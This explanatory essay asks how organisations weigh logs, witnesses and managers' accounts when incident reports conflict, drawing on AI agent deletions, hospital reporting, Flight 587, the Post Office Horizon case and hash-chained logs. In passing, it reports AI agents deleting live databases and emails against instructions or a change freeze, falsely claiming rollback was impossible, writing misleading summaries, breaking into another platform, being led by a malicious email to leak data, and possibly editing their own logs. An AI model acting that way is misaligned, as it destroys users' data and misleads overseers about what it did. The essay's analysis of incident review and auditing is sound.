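# When incident reports differ from what happened: how AI organisations decide which account to believe

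## What an incident report is and where it can part from the event

An incident report is a written account, by a person or a machine, of something that went wrong, and other people will act on it. Airlines, hospitals and factories run formal systems for collecting these reports. Companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) now need such systems too, but the software involved in an incident often supplies one of the accounts. An AI agent, which uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps, usually ends its work with a short statement of what it did. The engineers who watched may remember something else, and the computer's automatic records may fit either account. A manager has to approve one version to send out, so somebody has to decide which account to believe.

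An incident is an event in which a system or an organisation caused harm or acted outside its permissions. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Most official definitions are narrower. In *Name it to tame it*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) proposes using "AI incident" only for actual harm (to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment) and "AI hazard" for events that are only potentially harmful. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares current definitions and finds that they disagree on whether harm must have occurred. The European Union's AI Act counts only harm that has happened. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes near harm and alleged harm. California's SB 53, a law on the most capable models,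 requires actual harm for three of its four triggers. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring and so raises the risk of catastrophe.

Rules in some older fields cover near misses. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that international civil-aviation rules require investigators to examine them without assigning blame, and that the Basel II banking rules treat near-miss data as an input to risk management. Sidhu and colleagues found no comparable, widely adopted system for AI, so an engineer who stops a runaway agent just before it causes harm may have no established way to report it.

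### An invented example

The following incident is invented. At 02:10 a table of customer records disappears from a company's live database. Four accounts of it exist:

- The log, a record that software writes automatically as events occur, shows a deletion under an agent's credential, the digital key that lets a program act on the database. A human operator could have used the same credential.
- The agent's closing summary reads "cleanup complete, no data affected".
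- The on-call engineer says that she saw the agent issue the command, and that she had twice asked her shift lead to stop it.
- The manager's report reads "brief unavailability, operator error".

Deletions like this have happened. The founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, says in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* that a coding agent wiped the company's live database and backups on April 24, 2026, with a single call to the company's cloud provider.

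### From the event to the published account

The event at 02:10 is followed by an automatic record, a first report, an internal review and the published account that a customer eventually reads.

Many events are never recorded. For *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) checked whether hospitals' own reporting systems had captured harm events that an earlier review had identified among Medicare patients. According to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025), 154 hospitals answered questions about 266 events. Their systems had missed 49% of the events, and the status of another 16% was unclear. In 2012 the same office had put the missing share at 86%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*, so hospitals may have improved a good deal. Some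 events went unrecorded because staff defined harm narrowly. They often explained that they had not thought of the event as harm, or that recording it was not standard practice.

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. Customers and engineers, rather than automated monitors, had reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative-AI services, against 13.7% in other cloud services. False alarms were also more common, at 11.0% against 3.8%. This is partly because engineers had adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of service, and because users are often the ones who notice when a model gives a bad answer. These percentages cover only detected incidents. Unlike the hospital inspectors, the Microsoft researchers had no independent list to check against,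 so nobody can tell from their data how many events both people and monitors missed. The missed events might include an agent changing a few hundred addresses, which is less likely to bring quick complaints than the loss of a customer table.

Even when software records an event, the record can lack the context needed to explain it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator needs: the agent's instructions, the web pages and other material it took in, its actions and their results, the model's reasoning, and the timestamps and identifiers that link them. Much of this is in the transcript, the step-by-step record of one agent's run, which often includes the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts or answers. A database log holds far less. In the invented case, it holds a time, a command and the name of a credential,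 which identifies the key but not who used it. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the agent at PocketOS used a token that was intended for a limited function but carried broad permissions. Anyone reading only the cloud provider's log would presumably have seen a valid key and a valid command.

Records also expire. Ezell and colleagues found that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it detected a breach of its usage policies, and that approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for no storage at all. Context can also be lost during a run, because agent software often shortens the earlier part of a long session to make room, which engineers call compaction. AI Investigations, a site for people who investigate AI incidents, describes an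 agent that in February 2026 deleted emails in bulk from the inbox of a director at Meta, despite an explicit instruction not to act. The usual explanation, compaction, is the operator's own reconstruction, which nobody else has examined. The site also advises investigators to establish whether the agent could write to its own log, since such a log is not independent evidence of what the agent did.

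The frontline staff, the people who saw or handled the incident as it happened, then write the first report. They may have little idea yet why it happened, so they guess. The European Commission's reporting template allows for this. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the likely cause goes in the first report and the definitive cause in the final one. This is sensible if somebody later checks the guess, but the working conditions of on-call engineers do not encourage that. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the serious incidents that Chen and colleagues studied, yet only 7.6% of the fixes were changes to code, because engineers on tight deadlines choose quicker fixes, such as rolling back to an earlier version. Once the service is running again, there is less pressure to check the first guess. In the invented case, one of the earliest accounts is the agent's self-report, its own statement of what it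 did, and a tired reader could easily copy "no data affected" from it straight into the ticket.

A post-mortem is the fuller review that an organisation writes afterwards, with a timeline, causes and remedies. Around this time managers may also revise the severity level, the grade that decides who hears of an incident and how fast. Early judgements of seriousness can be badly wrong. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff at OpenAI looked into a June 27 alert about agents moving through the network and let the evaluation continue, weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Changing a grade can also affect later research. Chen and colleagues studied in depth only high-severity incidents with a detailed root cause, so a study like theirs would leave out an incident that a manager had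 regraded to medium.

Managers can change the wording as well as the grade. In December 2025 an Amazon service that helps customers track their cloud costs went down in one region. Four people familiar with the matter described a 13-hour interruption to the Financial Times, according to GeekWire. They said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon replied publicly that the interruption was "brief" and caused by "user error", namely misconfigured access controls, and that no customer had inquired about it. There was also an internal post-mortem, according to The Decoder.

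The two versions contradict each other less than their tone suggests, because someone can give an agent too much access and the agent can still pick the destructive option. Each side calls a different one of these the cause, which affects what readers investigate. A reader of "user error" will check the access settings, while a reader of the Kiro story will check the agent. Fortune (2026) describes a man named Grigorev whose own account included both his mistakes and the agent's action. After a setup mistake on a new laptop, an agent erased his site's live database, which held years of course data. He wrote that he had relied on the agent too much and had removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion. "Operator error" in the invented report could likewise be true and still leave out what the agent did.

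Even a good internal record may not reach anyone outside the organisation. In a companion memorandum, HHS OIG identified 15 events that hospitals had recorded in their own systems and had a duty to report to outside authorities. The hospitals had reported only 5, though the sample is tiny. Companies also publish what happened without explaining why. Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw through which a malicious email could extract confidential data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. The public advisories omit the details needed to pinpoint how and why the agent complied.

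A correction may never reach people who have read a wrong account. Reports of the PocketOS incident disagree about how it ended, so at least one of them gives its readers the wrong idea. Techzine reports that PocketOS could not fully recover the last few months of data. Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* reports that the company got its data back two days later. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the organisation's public incident monitor with an AI-generated summary, lists a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss".

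In July 2025, a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a customer's live database during an explicit freeze on changes. The agent claimed that a rollback was impossible. AI Investigations records that it was possible, yet OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) gives the outcome as "permanent data loss". Replit's chief executive said that a full post-mortem was under way, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, but as of June 2026 AI Investigations listed no published investigation. Amazon says that other outlets kept repeating claims about outages on its shopping site after the Financial Times had corrected some of them, though this is only Amazon's account. Dated updates are an easy partial remedy. OpenAI (2026) put them at the top of its first notice on the Hugging Face incident, so that late readers see the newer findings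 first.

### Error, omission and falsehood

An honest error is a false statement that the writer had reason to believe. An omission leaves out something the reader needed, even if every sentence in the report is true. A deliberate falsehood is a statement that the writer knew was false. A reviewer is anyone who must decide what happened from the available accounts. Reviewers can seldom tell which of these problems they are looking at from the wording of a report, and what the writer had seen before writing it is better evidence.

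Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes a clear case of error. A user asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent proceeded as if it had succeeded and lost each file it then tried to move into the nonexistent folder.

The same test applies to "no data affected". If the transcript contains a database reply that no rows had changed, the agent's summary is an honest error. If the reply gave a count of forty thousand deleted rows and the agent wrote the sentence anyway, honest error is hard to believe. Whether "deliberate" is the right word for a language model is a further dispute, and the chain of thought may not resolve it because, as Ezell and colleagues caution, it is not always faithful to the reasoning behind the output. If the agent had written only "cleanup complete", the summary would have been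 an omission. The manager's case depends on whether the manager had heard of the engineer's two requests. If so, leaving them out of the report was at least an omission.

A reviewer also can't simply count the accounts on each side. If the manager wrote the report from the agent's summary, their agreement that little happened comes from one source. Corroboration is support from an independent account. The log partly corroborates the engineer's account because the credential was the agent's, but the manager's version remains possible because an operator could have used that credential. A reviewer can put rough numbers on how much the log supports each account.

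There are four main views on which account should count most. The first is to trust the record, because software wrote it before anyone had a reason to distort the story. The second is to start with the people who were present, because they know things that no log captured, such as the requests to the shift lead. The third is to let managers settle the official account, because they can compare all the others and are accountable for the result. The fourth is to let outsiders decide, because everyone inside has a stake in the answer. According to The Decoder, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has urged this for the most serious agent incidents.

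## The case for trusting machine records over people's accounts

People who would put the record first have two reasons besides its early timing. A log entry reads the same a year later, and a database has no personal stake in what it records. The manager who wrote "brief unavailability, operator error" and the engineer who says she asked her shift lead to stop the agent both have jobs to lose.

Trusting machine records can protect junior staff. An engineer whose word counts for little against a manager's can point to a timestamp. In the invented incident, the log is the only evidence for the engineer's account that did not come from her.

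### What happens to people's memories

*Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, a 1974 paper by the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer, describes an experiment in which 150 students watched a short film of a car crash. The researchers asked 50 of them how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, asked another 50 the same question with the verb "hit", and asked the last 50 nothing about speed. A week later, they asked everyone whether they had seen any broken glass. The film showed none, but 16 of the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 7 of the "hit" group and 6 of the group not asked about speed. Most people in every group answered correctly, but more than twice as many reported glass after "smashed" as after "hit". The verbs in incident forms, often chosen in a hurry, could distort people's accounts in the same way.

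Colleagues can have the same effect on each other. In *Memory Conformity*, Fiona Gabbert, Amina Memon and Kevin Allan (2003) showed the members of each pair videos of the same scene, shot from different angles so that each person saw details the other could not. The participants believed they had watched the same film. Of those who then talked it over with their partner, 71% later reported at least one detail they could only have got from the partner. Some may simply have trusted the partner, without misremembering anything, but a reviewer who reads their statements can't tell the difference. On-call engineers usually spend hours in a shared chat channel before any of them writes a statement, so three statements that agree may come from one person's guess.

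Witnesses to real events can do much better than this. John Yuille and Judith Cutshall (1986) interviewed 13 people who had seen a fatal shooting in Canada four to five months earlier. Their accounts were still mostly accurate, and leading questions had little effect on them. Thirteen volunteers from one case are limited evidence, but the laboratory results justify checking witnesses' accounts against evidence that nobody could have influenced, rather than assuming that witnesses are usually wrong.

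### Flight 587

Aviation has had such a check for decades in the flight recorder, a crash-protected device that stores measurements such as speed, height and the positions of the controls. American Airlines Flight 587 crashed in New York on November 12, 2001, killing all 260 people on board and five on the ground. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, gathered 349 witness accounts in the months that followed. Of these witnesses, 52% said they had seen fire while the aircraft was in the air. Eighteen percent said it had turned right, and another 18% said it had turned left.

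The recorder data showed the rudder, the movable panel on the tail fin, swinging repeatedly from side to side. The NTSB concluded in 2004 that the co-pilot's excessive use of the rudder pedals had overloaded the tail fin until it broke off. It thought witnesses who reported seeing fire had most likely seen escaping fuel or surging engines after the aircraft began to break up. Many of them had therefore mistaken a real, later event for the start of the accident. More interviews would not have helped, because nobody on the ground could have seen the co-pilot's feet.

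The recorder's data was imperfect too, because one of the aircraft's computers smoothed the rudder readings before the recorder stored them. Investigators could still work out how far and how fast the rudder had moved because they knew how the smoothing worked and had other measurements to check the result against. The best-known British case of trust in a computer record lacked both conditions.

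### Horizon

The British state owns the Post Office, but self-employed sub-postmasters run most of its branches. In 1999 the Post Office began to introduce Horizon, an accounting system that the technology company Fujitsu developed and maintained. Staff entered each sale, deposit and pension payment at the counter, and Horizon used these entries to calculate how much cash and stock the branch should hold. The sub-postmaster then counted the cash and stock, and if the count was lower, the branch had a shortfall.

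A shortfall was therefore the difference between two numbers, one of which came from the software. It could have been caused by theft, a mistake at the counter, or an error in Horizon's figure. The Post Office maintained that Horizon was robust, so in practice it considered only theft and mistakes. It demanded that sub-postmasters cover the losses, and many paid from their savings. It prosecuted others itself, since English law allows private prosecutions.

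Denials did not help the sub-postmasters, because a thief would deny stealing too. Many sub-postmasters have said that the Post Office's helpline staff told them nobody else was having the same trouble. Hundreds of similar denials from people who had never met are much stronger evidence than a single denial, because they corroborate each other, but the Post Office judged each one on its own against the computer's records.

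Seema Misra ran a Post Office branch in Surrey. At her trial in 2010, her lawyers blamed Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, and called their own computer expert, who had only limited access to the system's data. The jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000. She was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* reports that, according to evidence given to the later public inquiry, the Post Office knew Horizon had faults that sub-postmasters could not see, but did not tell the people it was prosecuting.

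The civil courts examined Horizon properly only when 555 sub-postmasters sued as a group. Mr Justice Fraser gave judgment on the software on December 16, 2019. Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020), in *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation*, write that the court found numerous issues with Horizon. They acted for the claimants, but the judgment is at least as harsh as their summary. Fraser found that bugs could create false shortfalls in branch accounts and had done so many times. He also found that the original version was not remotely robust, and that Horizon Online, which replaced it in 2010, was only somewhat better until a later version arrived in 2017.

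An appendix to the judgment, the High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019), lists the faults and the years in which they affected branches. The first is the "receipts and payments mismatch". When a sub-postmaster followed a particular series of steps at the end of an accounting period, this bug removed a discrepancy from the branch's screen but left it in the Post Office's central accounts, so the books appeared to balance at the branch even though the Post Office saw a debt.

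Fraser also found that Fujitsu staff could remotely insert, change and delete branch data without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, although the Post Office had long denied that anyone outside a branch could alter its accounts. Some of these remote changes could look like the branch's own work, so an entry under a sub-postmaster's name did not prove that the sub-postmaster had made it.

Solicitors Journal reports that the Post Office secured more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015, while Computer Weekly's *Post Office chair defends 'inappropriate and harmful' position on Capture appeals* puts the number that the government set out to overturn in 2024 at around 900. Cases brought by other prosecutors probably account for most of the difference. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's. Parliament then took the unusual step of quashing most of the rest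 by statute, in the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024.

The Act did not cover Capture, an earlier Post Office program that ran on individual computers. Computer Weekly reports that the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, has sent three convictions based on pre-Horizon systems to the Court of Appeal and is reviewing around 30 more. The Post Office is contesting all three appeals, even though its chairman has told members of Parliament that legislation should overturn the Capture convictions as a group.

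Defenders of the record-first view have a good reply to the Horizon case, which seems to refute it. Much of the evidence that vindicated the sub-postmasters came from other records, Fujitsu's internal notes of faults and fixes, which engineers had written as they found them. On this reading, the Post Office trusted one record and withheld another that contradicted it. This supports a version of the view in which reviewers see all the records, but not a rule that computer records always override people's accounts. English criminal courts had been working under something close to that rule.

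### The presumption that the computer was working

The law had earlier put the burden on whoever relied on the computer. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sets out the old test, in section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. Before a court could admit a computer-produced statement as evidence, they had to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made it inaccurate. They also had to show that "at all material times the computer was operating properly", or that any fault had not affected the document. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended repealing section 69 without replacing it.

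Since 2000 the courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly, but a defendant can rebut this presumption. If there is evidence that the software may not have been working, the party relying on it must prove that it was.

Defendants need only show that the system "may not have been working", but they are unlikely to have evidence of this without access to the system, as Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out. A sub-postmaster had a screen and some printouts, while Fujitsu and the Post Office had the fault records. According to Solicitors Journal, the barrister Paul Marshall argues that the Law Commission wrongly assumed that most computer errors are visible to the operator and that most come from what the operator typed. The receipts and payments mismatch was a counterexample to the first assumption, because it hid the discrepancy from the operator. According to the same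 article, the Post Office had argued for the change in the law when the Law Commission consulted on it.

People disagree about how much the presumption is to blame. Boing Boing's *Courts in UK may stop treating computer data as legally infallible* (2024) notes that apparently nobody invoked it in the Horizon cases, though the author thinks it shaped them anyway. In *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, the ministry blames the wrongful convictions on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and adds that no change to the presumption would stop a party from misleading a court. This argument has some merit, since under the old section 69 the Post Office would presumably have produced a witness to declare that Horizon worked. But a prosecutor who must demonstrate reliability has to look at the fault records first, and misleading the court would then mean lying about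 them, which is riskier than staying silent. The ministry accepts that a change could leave defendants better equipped to question such evidence.

Its call for evidence closed in April 2025. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed bringing back section 69 through an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill, as Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records. In March she proposed a different version, which would have removed the presumption and admitted computer evidence where nobody challenged it, where nobody reasonably could, or where the court was satisfied that it was reliable. According to Parallel Parliament, she withdrew this too after the minister promised to address the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run cases. Lord Arbuthnot, a longtime campaigner for the sub-postmasters, was willing to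 give the minister the benefit of the doubt but complained that this approach would leave the "absurdity" of the presumption in place.

The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, approved draft amendments in May, with adjustments, so that ministers could consult the peers who had spoken in the debate (*Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026*, 2026). The draft is meant to make parties comply with existing law, including a requirement to prove that the information people entered into a machine was accurate, which is different from proving that the machine processed it correctly. The committee's June minutes do not mention the subject (*Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026*, 2026). New procedure rules came into force on October 5, 2026, but the committee had approved their contents at the May meeting, when the computer-evidence draft was only going out for consultation. The presumption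 therefore still appears to be in force in late 2026.

The committee's members discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer was working, which explains their caution. The ministry similarly argues that a revived section 69 could now cover text messages and emails, which appear in a great many prosecutions, as well as accounting software. Lord Arbuthnot responded by reading out international comparisons that the minister had sent him. According to these, France requires digital evidence to be shown to be reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to pass formal tests before courts rely on their output, and India requires authentication under a strict statutory process. He said criminal justice in those countries had not ground to a halt. This is a fair reply to the most alarming predictions, but the summary he read out doesn't show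 how thoroughly those courts check digital evidence in practice.

### What a log needs before it deserves priority

A company that reviews its own incidents can set stricter rules than a criminal court because it controls what its systems record. It could start with the ministry's proposed distinction between evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's balances, and evidence that a device merely captures, such as text messages. The distinction isn't always clear, since the ministry counts breathalyser readouts as captured evidence although a breathalyser calculates its result from a sensor reading. It still helps with AI incidents. A log entry for a delete command is close to captured evidence. An agent's closing summary is generated and may be false, so it should not be trusted as much as a log just because a machine wrote it.

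Even a captured record needs four properties before a reviewer should rank it above a person's account.

**Completeness.** The log must cover every action of the kind in dispute, or at least make its gaps visible. If the database numbers its entries and number 4,117 is missing, a reviewer knows to ask about it. Without numbers, a missing entry looks the same as an event that never happened. Whole records can also go missing. Lord Beamish told the House of Lords, in the March debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament, that when campaigners first raised the Capture cases, the Post Office said it had no information about the system. The campaigners had to piece together how it worked from people who came forward.

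Fujitsu's remote access showed that the name on an entry does not settle who acted. In the invented incident, the company could have prevented most of the doubt by giving the agent its own credential, which no operator could use. The log would then have shown whether the agent or an operator deleted the table, which is the main point the engineer and the manager disagree about.

Computers' clocks drift apart unless something synchronises them. Suppose the chat server runs forty seconds ahead of the database. The engineer sends her second request to stop the agent at 02:09:40, twenty seconds before the deletion at 02:10:00, but the chat server stamps her message 02:10:20. Anyone comparing the two logs will wrongly conclude that she asked too late, even though both systems worked as designed. Companies can avoid this by setting all their clocks from one source and recording how far each has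 drifted.

Records should be stored where the party they describe cannot change them. An agent that can edit its own transcript can alter the evidence against itself. Sending each entry immediately to a separate system that allows additions but not edits prevents this. The same rule should apply to people. If the manager whose decision is under review can edit the log, the log is no more independent than the manager's report.

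These conditions are demanding, and meeting them still doesn't solve a problem Baroness Kidron raised in the March debate, which is how people can dispute a computer's output without proper access to the system that produced it. A log can have all four properties and still be useless to the on-call engineer if only her manager may read it.

### Hash chains

An administrator may be able to alter records even in storage designed to prevent changes. A hash-chained log makes such tampering visible. It relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short string of characters, here called a fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, but changing one letter gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find another text with the same fingerprint.

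In a chain, the software calculates each fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint. If $m_n$ is the text of entry $n$ and $H$ is the hash function, then the fingerprint of entry $n$ is $h_n = H(h_{n-1}, m_n)$. The three entries below use invented fingerprints, far shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Text | Previous fingerprint | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:08 agent credential opens session | none | 7c1e |
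| 2 | 02:10 agent credential deletes customer table | 7c1e | b04a |
| 3 | 02:11 agent credential closes session | b04a | e592 |

Suppose somebody later changes "customer table" in entry 2 to "temporary table". A reviewer who recalculates the fingerprint of entry 2 now gets, say, 31d8. The log still has b04a there, and entry 3 was built on b04a, so the reviewer knows that somebody altered the log at or before that point.

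A careful forger would recalculate everything from entry 2 onwards to make the chain consistent again, but it would then end in a different fingerprint, perhaps 90cf instead of e592. A company can expose this by giving the latest fingerprint to somebody the forger can't reach, such as a customer, an auditor or a regulator. The fingerprint is only a few characters long and reveals nothing about the contents of the log. In 1995 Surety, a company founded on the work of the cryptographers Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, began printing such fingerprints every week in the classified advertisements of the New York Times, where nobody could quietly replace them. A forger can still rewrite or cut off anything recorded after the last fingerprint was sent out, so a company that sends one every midnight would have left the 02:10 deletion open to alteration for almost a day.

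A chain can't prove that an entry was true when the software wrote it. Fujitsu protected Horizon's archived audit files with checksum seals, a simpler relative of the hash chain, and its witnesses told courts that the seals guaranteed the integrity of the data. A seal can show that a file has not changed since it was archived. If a bug had already put a false shortfall into the branch's accounts, the false figure would still pass the check. A chain also can't show events that the software never recorded. In the invented incident, it could establish that the deletion entry is the one the database wrote at 02:10, but not who was using the credential. If the engineer made her two requests to her shift lead aloud, no log contains them.

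## The case for starting with the people who were there

The log of the invented incident shows that someone or something deleted a table at 02:10. A reviewer who starts with the on-call engineer also hears that she saw the danger in time and that her shift lead did nothing about it. Her account may be more useful than the log for preventing another deletion, since a better credential would not have made the shift lead listen.

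People who favour starting with those who were present object that the usual written report gives a time, a place and a category but leaves out the circumstances in which people acted. A reader can't tell from it what each person knew at each moment, how much other work they had, or whether they were afraid to speak up. It seldom mentions the team's habitual workarounds or the warnings someone spoke aloud, and it may record the effect on the people harmed only as a severity level. This objection doesn't depend on witnesses being more accurate than machines.

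### What a form leaves out

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) reproduces a hospital entry about a patient who fell in or near a bathroom in October 2008. Staff had already rated her risk of falling as high, and nurses had walked her to the bathroom several times. This time she got up alone. She complained of rib pain, but radiology confirmed no injury. Staff graded the harm as minor and entered "N/A" under contributing factors.

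The entry is competent and probably true. It mentions a sensor in her mattress, but not whether it sounded. It has a field for whether the hospital adjusted her bill, but none for how many other patients the nurses were looking after. The entry could have looked the same if the alarm had been broken for a week or one nurse had been covering for two.

A death in England shows how much more staff can add when asked. In 2005 Elaine Bromiley's doctors anaesthetised her for a routine sinus operation and then could not get enough oxygen into her lungs. *Using clinical supervision to improve the quality and safety of patient care* describes how analysing the different professionals' accounts revealed the communication problems that led to her death. In the table below, the left column is invented and imitates the fields of a hospital form, and the right column gives what came out afterwards.

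| Form-style entry | Fuller account |
|---|---|
| Event type: airway complication during anaesthesia | Three consultants kept trying to insert a breathing tube, although guidance for this emergency called for opening the windpipe through the neck. |
| Equipment available: yes | A nurse had fetched the equipment for opening the windpipe and told the doctors it was there. They did not use it. |
| Escalation: intensive-care bed requested, then cancelled | A nurse booked the bed, then cancelled it because the doctors' reaction made her think she was overreacting. |
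| Contributing factors: difficult airway | Nurses said they had known what was needed but had not known how to raise it with the consultants. |
| Outcome: death | She died 13 days later, leaving a husband and two young children. |

The left-hand column is accurate, but a hospital that had only that column would probably send its anaesthetists on an airway course. The fuller account also suggests teaching teams how a nurse can interrupt a consultant. The nurses' belief that they had known what to do may partly reflect hindsight, but colleagues could confirm that they fetched equipment and booked a bed. Nobody could have learned from the phone record why the nurse cancelled the booking.

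### How an account changes on its way to managers

Even when staff tell a full story, the reporting system may not preserve it. *Constructing and re-constructing narratives of patient safety* (Waring, 2009) follows such stories through a large British teaching hospital. Staff first told them to each other, with emotion and shared ideas about who was responsible for what. The incident form then reduced them to tick-boxes and set categories, leaving what Waring calls "narrow narratives". Finally, risk managers removed the author from the account and rebuilt it around their own assumptions about what the hospital should learn.

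One hospital can't show how common this is, but newer work on maternity services suggests that forms still have a similar effect. *Beyond the report* (2026) compares what clinicians said with what their incident reports contained. The reports were mostly short descriptions of tasks. Staff repeatedly filled in mandatory fields about documentation, transfers and monitoring, but less consistently described communication breakdowns that came from hierarchy or language barriers. A hospital that counted these reports could conclude that documentation was its main safety problem, when the count was high because the form had mandatory fields about it.

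A short report can also hide how bad an incident was. *Revealing the hidden harms in end-of-life care* (2026) examines reports about injectable medicines that staff had graded as "no harm". The reports that reviewers regraded as harmful tended to be longer and to describe the effect on the patient and family. Those that kept their grade were brief accounts of a failed process, such as a sedative count at a patient's home that was two ampoules short. The comparison is partly circular, because reviewers can't find harm that the writer never mentioned, and some of the brief reports may have left out suffering too.

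Forms don't have to be this bare. In *Narrativizing errors of care*, Iedema, Flabouris and colleagues (2006) studied 124 incident reports from retrieval medicine, in which teams collect patients from distant accident sites. They argue that written narratives let doctors raise problems without blame, and that writing them might be therapeutic. However, they also say that doctors publicly show concern in these reports, which expose their feelings to the organisation that manages them. A doctor who knows this has a reason to write with the manager in mind, so a fuller narrative isn't necessarily more candid. *Describing failures of healthcare* summarises Waring's finding that staff added details to their formal reports to justify what they had done or to deflect blame.

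Macrae (2015) argues in *The problem with incident reporting* that longer forms are the wrong remedy. In his view, healthcare copied aviation's reporting systems without the investigations that made them useful, so it ended up counting reports instead of learning from them. Falls made up about a fifth of the 1.7 million incidents in the national reporting system of Britain's National Health Service (NHS), and staff learn very little from one more report of an ordinary fall. A drop in reports is also hard to interpret, since it could mean that care has become safer or that staff have grown tired of reporting.

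Macrae treats a report as one person's partial view, whose main purpose is to trigger an inquiry. If a nurse gives a patient somebody else's medicine, that alone is reason to investigate. Asking her to write more on the form mostly adds details that may turn out to be wrong. He would put the effort into talking to people afterwards, which seems right, but somebody has to find the time. First-line managers interviewed for *Acting between guidelines and reality* wanted to analyse every report and reply to everyone who filed one, but they received so many that they left the "minor" ones unattended. Macrae would ask staff for fewer reports, with specific criteria for the serious or surprising events that most deserve an inquiry.

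### Incidents that nobody reports

Hospital staff do not report most harm to patients. For its 2012 study, the HHS Office of Inspector General started with 302 harm events that physicians had found in the medical records of a random sample of 780 Medicare patients. It then asked each hospital whether its incident reporting systems had captured the event. Hospitals answered for 293 events and had captured 40 of them, which gives a national estimate of about 14% (95% confidence interval 10% to 18%). Staff had reported only 2 of the 18 events that ended in death or permanent disability. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because some hospitals may have lost reports in the two years that had passed or withheld them over worries about liability.

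Staff tended to report what hospitals had trained them to notice. They reported all five falls that caused injury, but none of the 24 cases in which a patient received too much intravenous fluid. Administrators thought staff had not considered 62% of all the events reportable, often because nobody had made an obvious mistake or because the harm was a known side effect.

Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, found an even lower rate at three American hospitals with well-established safety programmes. They applied three detection methods to the same 795 patients and detected 393 events in total. Trained reviewers found 354 of these by searching each patient's chart for clues such as a dose of an antidote, checking whether harm had followed, and having a physician confirm the harm. Automated screening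 of discharge codes found 35, and the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems found 4.

Supporters of the record-first view can fairly cite these results, since reviewers who read medical records found far more harm than staff had reported. But nurses and doctors write much of a medical record, and in many cases they had presumably noted the relevant facts without thinking of them as an incident. The studies are strong evidence against waiting for staff to file a form. Neither tested asking staff directly, which is what the people-first view recommends.

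Part of the improvement in the inspector general's 2025 figures may reflect a change in method, because the newer study also counted other surveillance systems. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that the hospitals most often flagged the captured events through medical record reviews (54%) or real-time patient monitoring (40%). Hospitals may have become much better at detecting harm without their staff reporting more of it.

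Administrators interviewed for the 2012 study still valued staff reports above all for their detail about the circumstances and possible causes, but their own forms often failed to collect it. All 19 complete forms that the HHS Office of Inspector General obtained gave a date and a location, but only 10 covered contributing factors, and only 3 covered whether the event involved handing a patient over to other staff. The hospitals had not kept the full report for the other 21 reported events.

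### Work as described and work as done

Safety researchers distinguish between work as procedures describe it and work as people do it. The first is often called "work as imagined", a phrase associated with the Danish safety researcher Erik Hollnagel. Whoever writes a procedure can't foresee every shortage and delay, so the difference is seldom just laziness. Waring, McDonald and Harrison found that operating departments depend on other parts of the hospital for information, services and supplies. When these failed to arrive, staff had to break with established routines and concentrated on working quickly rather than safely.

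Suppose the company in the invented incident requires a second engineer to approve every change that an agent makes to the live database. Only one engineer works at night, so the shift lead routinely approves the whole night's changes in advance. The log shows an approval for every change, and a reviewer who compares it with the procedure will conclude that everyone complied. Someone on the night shift could explain that the approvals meant nothing, but she will probably say so only if she doesn't expect to be punished. The manager's phrase "operator error" would also mean much less if every operator worked this way.

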